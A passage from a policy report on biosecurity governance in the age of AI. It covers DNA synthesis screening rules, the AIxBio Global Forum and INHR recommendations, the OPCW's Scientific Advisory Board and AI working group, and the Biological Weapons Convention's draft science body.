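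Some suppliers have lost patience with this arrangement. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, calls the IGSC's system useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack has a commercial interest in rules that would bind his competitors, but his account of the incentives is still convincing because it applies to any safeguard that costs more than it earns.

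### A standard with one page on security

In March 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2, a standard that includes screening (ISO, 2024). The standard, which ISO sells for 159 Swiss francs, sets requirements for making synthetic double-stranded DNA and controlling its quality. Screening is a small part of it. The clause on biosafety and biosecurity has two short parts and, judging from ISO's contents list, takes up about a page.

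A company can follow the standard without telling anyone, so its publication doesn't show whether companies have adopted it. The standard could matter more if governments wrote it into law. In its notice to the people voting on the final draft, ISO said that national regulations may refer to ISO standards.

ISO (2026) records a proposal, received on 17 June 2026, for a third part on how to carry out the screening clause. It would extend to single-stranded DNA, RNA and benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. It would also cover customer checks, record-keeping and sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they are on no list. Although the proposed title includes "screening requirements", the document would create no legal obligations and prescribe no particular software. At that date, the proposal was at the first stage of ISO's process, 27 months after the original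 standard was published.

IBBIS, which also runs the managed-access scheme for screening research, is trying to turn such standards into practice. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) describes it as a Geneva-based non-profit. According to Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, IBBIS spent several years inside NTI before launching as a separate organisation in February 2024 and registering as a Swiss foundation that June. The site also lists about ten staff and a launch grant of $3 million from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the grant would have paid for about two years of staffing.

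Because IBBIS's Common Mechanism is free, small suppliers no longer have to build or buy their own screening software. IBBIS also runs a consortium on screening standards, which began consulting interested groups in January 2025 and is now drafting recommendations to strengthen existing standards. Harmonised guidance for policymakers is still listed as future work.

Free software removes one excuse for not screening, but a supplier still has to pay people to investigate the orders it flags. To judge IBBIS's effect, an assessor would want to know how many suppliers run the software on real orders and how many of those did no screening before, neither of which can be learned from download counts.

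### What the US rules change

The US government had been moving towards compulsory screening for some time. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), encouraged suppliers to adopt verifiable screening. It also made buying from suitable suppliers a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to the US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR). In practice, this relied heavily on what suppliers said about themselves. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* helped customers find companies that declared they followed the framework.

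In May 2025 a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned on 2 October that suppliers would have to start screening sequences by their function on 13 October, and that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. The replacement framework came out on 5 November 2026, three weeks after the screening requirement was due to start. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that this was 15 months after the order's deadline.

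Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that NIST has verified. Suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

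For suppliers with federally funded customers, this largely ends the honour system. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, relays the reactions of three US specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, but doesn't require them to.

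Suppliers that sell only to private customers can continue as before. NTI thinks companies serving both markets may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. Esvelt hopes they will, but nothing requires them to.

The companies themselves have asked for a law covering the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of US companies that make DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the groups. The DNA makers' signatures are much better evidence that the proposal is workable than the AI executives' are, because the duties would fall on the DNA makers, and it is easy to support duties for another industry.

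A Senate bill would do roughly what the letter asks. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. A similar bill is before the House. NTI wants Congress to combine the two, partly because a later president could revise the November policy unilaterally.

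US rules may also spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements because they want American customers. She also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission has put screening into its biotechnology bill, according to the US campaign group ARI (2026).

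If Hopkins is right, the US market could do more for screening than years of diplomacy. But NIST would then maintain the list of dangerous sequences for much of the world, and other governments would have no say in it. Suppliers might also face slightly different tests in the US, UK and EU. An international body could run the same set of sequences through each country's approved software and publish the differences, which would require only a small staff and no treaty.

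### What the AIxBio Global Forum has produced

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum covers all four kinds of safeguard. More than 25 people met online on 10 and 11 April 2024, just three months after the planning meeting. NTI reported that they included staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and representatives of multilateral institutions. One participant said that the benefits of AI would take investment but the risks would arise without it. The participants supported NTI's plan for the Forum, which would also develop a research agenda.

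In early June, NTI brought specialists together in Cambridge, England, and gave them a paper on how the Forum might work. According to NTI, the specialists proposed pilot projects for protecting biological design tools. NTI's July 2024 white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, compares seven organisations that might serve as models. It credits only two with producing technical standards or tools: IBBIS and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport.

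NTI saw ICAO as an attractive model because 193 countries accept its authority and its elected council reserves seats for the states most important to aviation. An AI body could give a larger voice to countries that build advanced models without excluding the rest. But ICAO takes an average of two years to write a standard, which NTI judged too slow for AI. NTI also thought a new UN body was unlikely. It recommended that the Forum begin as an independent organisation. The Forum could later join a UN agency, merge with the Partnership on AI, an existing non-profit, or stay independent and work with a growing group of willing governments.

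The two technical working groups met next, on 25 September and 17 October 2024, with more than 50 experts attending in total. One group dealt with safeguards for design tools, including the metadata project. The other asked for regular scans of new technology and standard ways of evaluating models, and was particularly interested in third-party evaluation.

The public statement followed in July 2025. Its more than 35 signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The AIxBio Global Forum called for governance and technical guardrails but left the choice of measures to others. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* was somewhat more specific. It recommended that governments and private funders pay for research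 on guardrails, that life-science funders consider biosecurity when they award grants, and that governments promote good practice once it has been identified.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists two scans of new technology among the work published in 2026. The spring scan found steady, incremental progress in biological tools and noted that better coding agents were making computational biology easier to enter. NTI and Concordia AI's working group on evaluation practice, which receives technical input from SecureBio, is meant to bring together Chinese and Western experts from organisations that build or run biological tests of AI systems. This is the most promising item on the list, because the group's members could change their own tests the week after a meeting. The launch notice describes planned work, so there are no results to judge yet.

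All of these are outputs. An effect would be a developer withholding a model, a funder changing its grant conditions or a government passing a rule because of the Forum. NTI's own account includes no such case. The closest candidate is the US AI Action Plan of 2025. NTI asked the government to prioritize safeguards for AI and biology, and the plan included synthesis screening. But members of Congress and a national commission on biotechnology were also pressing for screening, so the plan might have been the same without the Forum.

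The Forum is young, and influence on a company's private decisions is rarely visible to the public, so this evidence is not enough to call the Forum a failure. NTI could make the Forum's influence easier to judge by asking members each year what they had changed and publishing all the answers, including any left blank.

### Fewer than 3 per cent

According to a page for NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, fewer than 3 per cent of biological AI models have safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse. The figure suggests that much remains to be done, but the page names no study, gives no date and does not explain how the models were counted. Readers can't trace the figure to its origin from there, and it shouldn't serve as a baseline for measuring progress.

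The 3 per cent figure does not show what share of the dangerous tools have safeguards. Three per cent of the 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in the count cited earlier would be about 33. If only 100 of the tools were dangerous enough to need a safeguard, anywhere from none to a third of those 100 could have one.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a safeguard. A developer might leave sensitive data out of training, vet users, or publish the model with a licence that forbids misuse. The first two could make misuse harder, but a licence probably stops only people who read and follow it. A study could reasonably count all three or only technical barriers, but counting all three would find more models with safeguards.

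The low figure is still plausible. University groups build many of these tools and release them openly so that other scientists can check and use them, and most of these groups have no security staff. An international body could produce a better figure fairly cheaply by publishing its list of tools, saying which of them it considered dangerous and why, describing what it accepted as a safeguard, and repeating the count every year by the same method.

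### The INHR recommendations

In December 2025 INHR presented 20 recommendations in Geneva. They overlap with the Forum's work but are more detailed. The Forum asks governments and others to develop mechanisms, and INHR names several, including screening policies for DNA suppliers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines. INHR also proposes that each country appoint an official contact point for AI and biology, and that governments consider a process to give the BWC's members expert scientific support.

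INHR's wording is cautious. It recommends that governments "consider" its measures, and in several items it asks them only to explore, analyse or engage in dialogue. A government could fully follow some of these without changing any rules. Such a mixed group probably needed cautious wording to reach agreement.

The 14 endorsing organisations are an unusually mixed group, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. INHR has the endorsement of institutions, a somewhat stronger commitment than that of the signatories of the Forum's statement, who acted as individuals, with their employers listed only for identification. Unlike INHR's endorsers, the Forum's listed members include none with a Russian affiliation.

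The two efforts are not independent, though. Five of INHR's 14 endorsers also have someone among the Forum's named members: IBBIS, Concordia AI, Sentinel Bio, the Tianjin centre and the Indian institution. A diplomat who hears both groups recommend safeguards for biological AI models is therefore hearing partly from the same people.

INHR is also clearer about whether voluntary measures are enough. It suggests considering mandates and incentives where competition stops companies from adopting good practice on their own, provided the measures don't suppress useful innovation. Gammack's complaint about losing orders to careless competitors describes this situation.

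### Whether voluntary bodies are faster

People who favour voluntary bodies say that such bodies can act while a treaty's members are still arguing, and the dates give this claim some support.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NTI's planning meeting, January 2024 | The Forum's first meeting, April 2024 | 3 months |
| The Forum's first meeting, April 2024 | Its public statement, July 2025 | 15 months |
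| ISO's standard, March 2024 | A proposal for guidance on its screening clause, June 2026 | 27 months |
| The US order to replace the 2024 framework, May 2025 | The new policy in full force, October 2027 | 29 months, if it keeps to schedule |
| The reporter's smallpox order, 2006 | The IGSC's protocol, 2009 | About 3 years |
| The end of talks on a binding BWC protocol, 2001 | No protocol by late 2026 | 25 years and counting |

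The last row covers only one failed negotiation, which isn't enough to conclude that treaties are hopeless. The BWC itself came into force only three years after it opened for signature. Governments can move quickly when the major powers want the same thing, but at present those powers mostly disagree.

The table also makes the voluntary bodies look better than they should, because most of their rows end with a meeting or a document. The IGSC had a protocol in 2009, and 17 years later a supplier was still complaining about an honour system. If the goal is a market in which every supplier screens, the voluntary approach hasn't reached it either.

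These bodies have no binding authority, which matters more for some safeguards than for others. Synthesis screening needs somebody who can punish suppliers that don't comply, since one careless supplier can undo the work of the others. But a voluntary body can do a good job on definitions and tests with only partial support. For example, if the British and Chinese members of the evaluation group adopt the same test, they can compare their results even if everyone else ignores it.

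A treaty wouldn't automatically provide such a person or body. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members but has no inspectors to check that they comply. The November policy will probably change more behaviour in laboratories than another declaration in Geneva, because grants depend on following it.

Dependence on donors is a harder problem to solve. Founders Pledge paid for the dialogue behind INHR's recommendations and, if Longterm Wiki is right, for the launch of IBBIS. A change of priorities at one charity could therefore hurt two of the bodies discussed here. NTI saw the danger in 2024, when it wrote that the Forum should be protected from undue influence by any one organisation or government. It also wanted the Forum to be an independent entity with its own staff within two to three years. That period ends in July 2027, and in 2026 NTI still presented the Forum as one of its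 own programmes.

A body that depends on donors can be timid as well as short of money, because staff who need a grant renewed next year will hesitate to say that the last one achieved little. Government funding has a similar problem, as NIST's uncertain budget shows. The endowment behind IBBIS's managed-access scheme is a better model, though it requires a donor who is willing to give up control.

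Voluntary bodies have been most useful when a more powerful body took over their work. In the US, private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA synthesis companies agreed on a screening protocol in 2009. Official guidance followed in 2010, screening became a condition of funding in 2024, and outside verification was added in 2026. Because of the voluntary work, the government did not have to invent screening when it finally required it. The seventeen years from the protocol to outside verification is far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but most of that time passed after the voluntary work was done.

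A new international body would therefore add little by writing another screening standard. ISO has one and may add to it, IBBIS has software, and NIST is about to start testing. None of them independently reports which suppliers around the world screen their orders and how well they do it. The body could invite every supplier it can find to take the same confidential test each year, and publish the names of those that passed and those that declined. It should keep the details of any failure private until the supplier has fixed the fault, because a public list of weak suppliers would help malicious buyers choose where to order.

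## Independent advice: the scientific board of the chemical weapons treaty

A body that publishes the names of DNA suppliers who declined its test will annoy those companies, and probably their governments too. Other people will trust the list only if neither the companies nor the governments could have shaped it. Almost every expert body calls itself independent, so it helps to ask four narrower questions:

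1. Who appoints the experts?
2. Who sets the questions?
3. Who may change the text?
4. Who pays?

The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a good test case because its rules are public and it has written reports since 1998. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. A Director-General leads the OPCW's permanent staff, the Secretariat.

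### Appointments, questions, text and money

Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), each member state may nominate experts, but the Director-General chooses the 25 members after consulting the member states. The Director-General selects them with a fair spread of regions and scientific fields. Members serve "in their individual capacity as independent experts" for three-year terms, with a limit of two terms in a row.

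This wording means that members don't speak for their governments, but some still work for them. The rules expressly allow people from defence and military organisations. For example, the UK government announced that Dr Govan, a fellow at its defence laboratory, would join the Board in January 2020. He had been the senior scientific adviser for the clean-up in Salisbury after the Novichok nerve agent attack of 2018. It would be foolish for a board on chemical weapons to exclude people with that sort of experience, but anyone who depends on a government for a salary may still hesitate to embarrass it.

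Members must tell the Director-General about any activity that could affect their impartiality. The Director-General informs the other members and can ask that member to step aside, but the rules don't require anyone to inform the public. The Director-General can dismiss a member only for "just cause" and must give the Board written reasons, so members are better protected than those of WHO's advisory group.

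The Director-General also sets many of the Board's questions. In June 2013, for example, the Director-General asked which riot-control agents, such as tear gas, countries had to declare. OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*, a list of the Board's documents, includes advice on this from May 2014 and a further response from March 2017. Answers to narrow questions like this are clearly useful because somebody is waiting for them.

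The Board can also raise subjects without being asked. Its chair drafts the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, and the members can change it. The Board writes a broad survey of science for the treaty's review conferences, held about every five years. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* identifies this contribution to the conferences as the only end purpose the treaty gives the Board.

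The Board's greatest strength is its control over the text of its reports. Members adopt reports by consensus, and if they can't agree on the conclusions, the report records the minority view "as appropriate". The rules give neither the Director-General nor any government the power to edit a report, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The Board can draw on temporary working groups, which include outside experts, and it must attach their reports to its own "without modification".

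The Director-General sees some reports before governments do. For example, OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) has the same date as the report it answers, 22 February 2023. The Board meets in private, so outsiders can't tell whether an early reader has asked for changes.

Funding is the Board's weakest point. The OPCW asked for voluntary contributions to the Board's trust fund in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022. Members must declare each year who paid for them to attend extra meetings and working groups, which suggests that the OPCW doesn't always pay. *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), an unsigned blog essay and so a weak source, says members do this work outside their regular jobs. Voluntary funding lets a rich government pay for the subjects it cares about and leave the others short of money.

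### From the Board to the member states

After consulting the Board, the Director-General sets up a temporary working group and gives it a specific question and a deadline. A member of the Board chairs the group. The other members can come from governments' lists of nominees or from the Board's suggestions. The group sends its report to the Board's chair, with a copy to the Director-General. The Board reviews the report and sends any comments to the Director-General, who can then act.

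The Board's own reports also go to the Director-General, who writes a response for the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states. Big decisions go on to the Conference of the States Parties, where each state has one vote. Board members may formally approach governments only through the Secretariat.

The terms of reference don't oblige the Director-General to respond, but successive Directors-General have often done so, and fairly quickly. For example, the Director-General answered the Board's report of 31 May 2024 on 4 July, five days before the Council met (OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024)). The response to the next report, dated 4 April 2025, came on 10 June, before the Council's July meeting (OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025)). A written response is useful even when it makes few commitments, because readers can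 later compare it with what the OPCW did.

### Eighteen years on one group of chemicals

Advice takes much longer to have an effect when governments have to agree before anyone can act on it. The Board's longest-running example concerns chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the fentanyls, which can make people unconscious or stop them breathing. In the best-known case, Russia used such chemicals in 2002 to end the siege of a Moscow theatre, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department account quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

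The treaty bans chemical weapons but allows some uses of toxic chemicals in law enforcement. Governments disagreed about whether this exception let police spray these drugs into the air.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2003 | The Board raises concerns in its report for the first review conference |
| November 2017 | The Board's chair briefs delegates on the subject |
| April 2018 | The Board reports to the fourth review conference |
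| October 2019 | Governments submit a draft decision to the Executive Council |
| March 2021 | The Council adopts a decision |
| December 2021 | The Conference adopts a decision, by 85 votes to 10 |

The Conference decided that spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with the exception for law enforcement. But the dates don't prove that the Board caused this. OPCW (2021) listed the Board's 2018 report as further information when it announced the decision, but that is only weak evidence of influence. The Swiss ambassador said that more than 50 governments had sponsored the draft, and he presented it as an answer to Switzerland's long-standing concerns (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021). The Board probably helped most by keeping the subject on the record until enough governments wanted to act.

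Opponents also argued that the need for more science was a reason to wait. In 2020, when the Board had been commenting on the subject for 17 years, a Russian paper called for "an extensive study" and recommendations on a long list of terms before any decision (quoted in slides by Dando, 2020).

Russia did have a real technical complaint. Its envoy told TASS, the state news agency, that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. The Council had pointed out in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that the treaty's prohibitions aren't limited to listed chemicals. A longer study might have produced a useful list, but it couldn't have settled whether police should be allowed to spray the drugs at people, because that is a legal and political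 question.

The OPCW was able to adopt the decision because its members can vote. Ten members voted against it, and under a consensus rule a single objection would have been enough to stop it. But 98 of the 193 members abstained or did not vote, so the 85 supporters were fewer than half of the membership. The US State Department described the result as a "shared understanding", which overstates the agreement, since one of the countries the decision was mainly aimed at had voted against it.

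Governments did not take up some of the Board's advice. In 2003 the Board not only expressed concern but also advised that someone should monitor the results of programmes to develop "non-lethal" chemical weapons. OPCW's *Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017), a collection of the Board's statements, includes this advice. Governments don't seem to have formally rejected it, but the 2021 decision didn't revive it. The decision's supporters had argued, in a passage that Dando quotes, that it would impose no new obligations on member states. A government could therefore vote for the decision without letting anyone look at its own programme.

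Advice probably fails most often because governments ignore it, which is far easier than refusing it openly and having to give reasons. An advisory board could make its advice harder to ignore by publishing an annual list of its past recommendations, naming who was supposed to act on each and what they did.

### The working group on AI

The Board has had more success with AI, where the Director-General could do much of what it asked. In 2018 the Board recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing fields such as AI. It held a two-day workshop in June 2022, and at its spring 2024 session it recommended a temporary working group on AI (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General announced the group that July, and its one-year mandate began on 1 January 2025.

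The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 people from 14 member states. Only three of them were on the Board. Most of the others worked at universities, but the group also included employees of Google DeepMind, the chemistry software company Chemical.AI and the Austrian armed forces. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, worked for Accenture, a consultancy, and the vice-chair, Hajar Mousannif, worked for a Moroccan university.

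The full group met in person three times, in The Hague in April and September 2025 and in Shanghai in June. Members also met online every two weeks from March to November. They heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and divided the work among four subgroups. The members then had to agree on the findings by consensus.

The Director-General had given the group six technical areas to cover and nine questions to answer. Some questions were about risk, such as how to recognise misuse, and others were about the OPCW itself, such as which AI applications were mature enough for it to use. The questions shaped the group's 16 recommendations, eight of which are mainly about improving the OPCW's own work, for example by using AI to process countries' declarations or to train inspectors in simulated chemical plants.

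The findings on risk are broader and more tentative. The group concluded that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. It also thought that remote and automated laboratories might change the signs that inspectors look for, because users could have work done without handling materials themselves. It recommended that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs, talk to the companies that sell these tools, and form partnerships with AI developers and scientific journals. It concluded that no single assessment could remain sufficient because AI was changing so fast.

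These conclusions are plausible, but the group had no measurements of its own to support them. It relied on presentations and published research, including an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted would be very toxic. That experiment measured the model's capability but didn't test uplift. The group recommended technical assessments and practical exercises on automated laboratories, but it didn't propose an uplift trial like the one with novices in Boston.

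The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. These three compete in AI, so none of them could easily have steered the group through its funding. Company involvement is more of a concern, because the group recommended that the OPCW build or buy several AI systems, and some of its members worked for companies that sell AI products or services. Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI each supplied an invited speaker as well as a member. This does not show that the advice was biased, but readers could judge that better if the report's annexes listed people's declared interests and not only their employers.

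The group also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine contributions from different members into drafts, which the experts then reviewed. The rules on who may change a report were written long before this was possible. The group disclosed its method in an annex, and other expert bodies should do the same, especially when they write about the company whose model they used.

The report came out on 3 March 2026 and the OPCW publicised it eight days later, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) gives 5 May as the start of the Board's next session, so the public could read the unedited findings two months beforehand. The report came about 21 months after the Board's recommendation, which is quick for a treaty body but very slow relative to the pace of AI development.

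### What would work for biology

A new body on AI and biology could copy most of the Board's rules at almost no cost. Its experts could serve as individuals, publish their disagreements and keep control of their own text. It could also improve on the Board by publishing members' interests and paying for the work from a regular budget.

The OPCW's ability to act on advice would be much harder to copy. Fifteen of the AI group's 16 recommendations are mainly for the OPCW or its Secretariat to carry out. Only one, which calls for countries with advanced AI to help those with less, names the member states as partners. The Director-General still needs money from governments to hire AI specialists, but doesn't need a new treaty or 193 signatures to begin.

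The Secretariat also does a lot of practical work that can benefit from good advice. It checks that countries destroy the chemical weapons they have declared, and it regularly inspects military and industrial sites, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*. OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations in Syria might have been involved in the country's former chemical weapons programme. Since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 of them, collected 19 samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities gave them more than 50,000 pages of documents. Staff doing this work would use expert advice on better ways to search documents or identify samples.

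Even the OPCW can't do everything its advisers want. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", which implies that the number had fallen. The AI group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the OPCW can only try to persuade the companies that make these tools.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable staff. In late August 2026, its members were still revising the draft report of their talks on strengthening it, which include a proposal for an expert committee (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). Such a committee could adopt the AI group's six recommendations on monitoring and outreach almost unchanged, but the convention would have nobody to carry out most of the recommendations on inspections,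 declarations and staff training.

Biology also differs from chemistry in ways that would limit even a well-staffed organisation. A large chemical arsenal requires a lot of material, so inspectors can look for stockpiles and production plants. A contagious agent multiplies by itself, and a laboratory working on it for a vaccine may look much like one developing a weapon. Inspectors would therefore learn less from lists of declared sites.

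The AI group recommends that the OPCW use AI to look for dangerous chemicals, and ways of making them, that the treaty's current lists miss. The OPCW has confidentiality rules, and Board members sign secrecy agreements, so it has somewhere secure to keep the results. This recommendation would be particularly risky for a biology body to copy, because a similar search for dangerous pathogens could create a much worse information hazard. A committee of part-time experts with no secure office shouldn't attempt it.

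Governments planning a biological board should therefore decide who will receive its advice before they choose its members. They could name an official with staff and a budget, and require that official to respond publicly to each report within 60 days. The Director-General took 34 days to respond in 2024 and 67 in 2025, so the deadline would be demanding but realistic.

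## Advice by consensus: the Biological Weapons Convention's unfinished science body

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no Director-General who could appoint an expert panel or respond to its reports. Its roughly 190 members would have to create a science board themselves. They have been negotiating one by consensus since 2023, so a single objection can block it. The consensus rule explains much of the delay. It has also affected the board's proposed design, including who would sit on it, what it could study and how easily one government could shut it down.

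### From the failed protocol to the Working Group

Talks on a binding protocol stopped in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft that July. The members have never formally cancelled them, and the need for consensus can make it as hard to close an old process as to finish a new one. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still contains a clause protecting the negotiators' 1994 mandate.

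The next opportunity came in 2022. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists several events that brought governments back to the subject of verification, including Russia's accusation that year that the United States and Ukraine were engaged in biological weapons activity. According to GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, disagreement connected with such allegations prevented members from completing their usual article-by-article review of the treaty at the Ninth Review Conference. They still set up a Working Group, open to every member, on strengthening the convention.

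The same conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" two mechanisms, one to review science and advise members, and one to support international cooperation in peaceful uses of biology. This wording committed governments to work on a science body but not to establish one.

The Working Group had seven subjects to cover and 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. The conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the seventh session ended that December without a final report. Members then moved five meeting days from August 2026 to February for an eighth session, which left the total unchanged. The ninth session took place from 17 to 21 August, and the tenth and last will use the remaining five of the 60 days.

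### The two-part design

The chair's draft of October 2025 sets out the science body in detail. Delegates have since revised some of the text, most recently in a version that the BWC's secretariat circulated on 27 August 2026, but that month they were still negotiating over the same two permanent parts of the body.

The larger part is a Review Group, to which every member could nominate one expert. The group would meet for four days a year to make a first assessment of the chosen topics. If all 190 experts came and the meeting ran six hours a day, each would have about seven and a half minutes to speak.

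The smaller part would be a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts. It would take the Review Group's assessment, study the same topics over two three-day meetings, and write an annual report with findings and recommendations. If a question needed more work, governments could approve a temporary working group of up to 15 people, who could come from outside the body. Before each Review Conference, the body would also prepare a broad study of what new science meant for the convention.

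The Committee's size and terms of service closely follow those of the OPCW's board, but governments would jointly select its members at a Review Conference.

Under the draft, Committee members should come from research institutions, universities, biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations. AI developers are not listed, though "biological industry" might be read broadly enough to include an AI company with a large biology team, and a temporary working group could invite people from any industry. The draft also gives preference to candidates who already know how the convention works, which few AI researchers do.

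The October text doesn't mention AI by name, only "emerging and converging technologies". The body could still study AI, but a Review Conference would first have to approve a broad theme that included it. Cassidy Nelson has suggested that AI and the life sciences be the first theme. This matters because, if the conference chose only other themes, the body might have to wait about five years for another chance.

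The body's reports would not be binding. The experts would meet in closed session, and the secretariat "may" post their findings online, so publication isn't guaranteed. The draft doesn't require anyone to respond to a report, so a government that disliked one could leave it unanswered, as OPCW members did with some of their board's advice.

The proposed funding is sounder than the OPCW's. Compulsory contributions from the BWC's members would pay for the Committee's ten days of regular meetings each year and its members' participation. Temporary working groups might still depend partly on donations, and could not start until enough had arrived.

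The staffing is less clear. One annex of the draft adds three posts to the secretariat only for the science body. Another adds three posts to cover the science body, the cooperation mechanism and several other new duties, for a total of seven staff. The two annexes are consistent only if the cooperation mechanism gets no new staff. If the three people have to serve both mechanisms, the experts will probably do much of the drafting and background research themselves, on top of their regular jobs.

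### The rehearsal in Trieste

In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, brought biosecurity experts together in Trieste, Italy, to simulate how such a body would work, using AI as the topic. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), the body should help governments weigh the benefits and risks of new science, share knowledge of new developments, meet their treaty obligations and prevent misuse.

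The project produced two reports, one on the procedure and one on AI's possible impact on biosecurity and on cooperation under the convention. In April 2024 the organisers held a webinar with UNIDIR and the diplomats leading parts of the negotiations. The InterAcademy Partnership concluded that the proposed mechanism was feasible and valuable.

The organisers were judging their own exercise, but their conclusion is easy to believe, since a group of invited specialists ought to be able to write a useful paper on AI. However, the InterAcademy Partnership could choose its own experts and subject, while the real body would need the agreement of about 190 governments. A harder test would let governments nominate the experts, include a few countries that are accusing each other of breaking the treaty, and allow any participant to hold up the report. Nobody in the negotiations seems to doubt that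 scientists can assess AI, but it is unclear how much control over them governments will insist on keeping.

### Where one objection could stop the work

The October draft gives governments or experts several chances to block something.

| Decision | How it would be taken | What one objection could do |
|---|---|---|
| Broad themes for study | A Review Conference decides by consensus | Keep AI off the list, usually for about five years |
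| The 25 Committee members | A Review Conference appoints them after consultations | Delay the appointments or force out a nominee |
| The topic of a temporary working group | A written silence procedure | Prevent the study |
| The members of that working group | Another written silence procedure | Prevent the group from starting |
| The experts' reports | Consensus among the experts, with minority views included | Hold up a report |
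| Renewal of the body | The next Review Conference | Possibly close the body |

Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless a government objects in writing before a deadline. This is easier than getting every government to vote yes, because governments with no opinion don't have to act. But any one government can still block a proposal, and a temporary working group would have to go through the procedure twice without an objection.

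Under the draft, experts would adopt reports by consensus, but each report would include any minority views. In practice, every expert would have to agree to the report's release, but not to all its findings. This works well as long as dissenters are content to appear as a minority. If one of them refuses to let the report go out, the draft has no fallback such as the published vote that the US biosecurity board used in the bird flu case, which split 12–6.

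Renewal may be the most important row of the table. The science body would need a new mandate at the next Review Conference. If that decision requires consensus, one hostile government could close the body by withholding its agreement. Under the same draft, the secretariat would continue "unless decided otherwise" by the members, so a single friendly government could keep it running under consensus. Applying the wording that members have already drafted for the secretariat to the science body would protect it from a single opponent.

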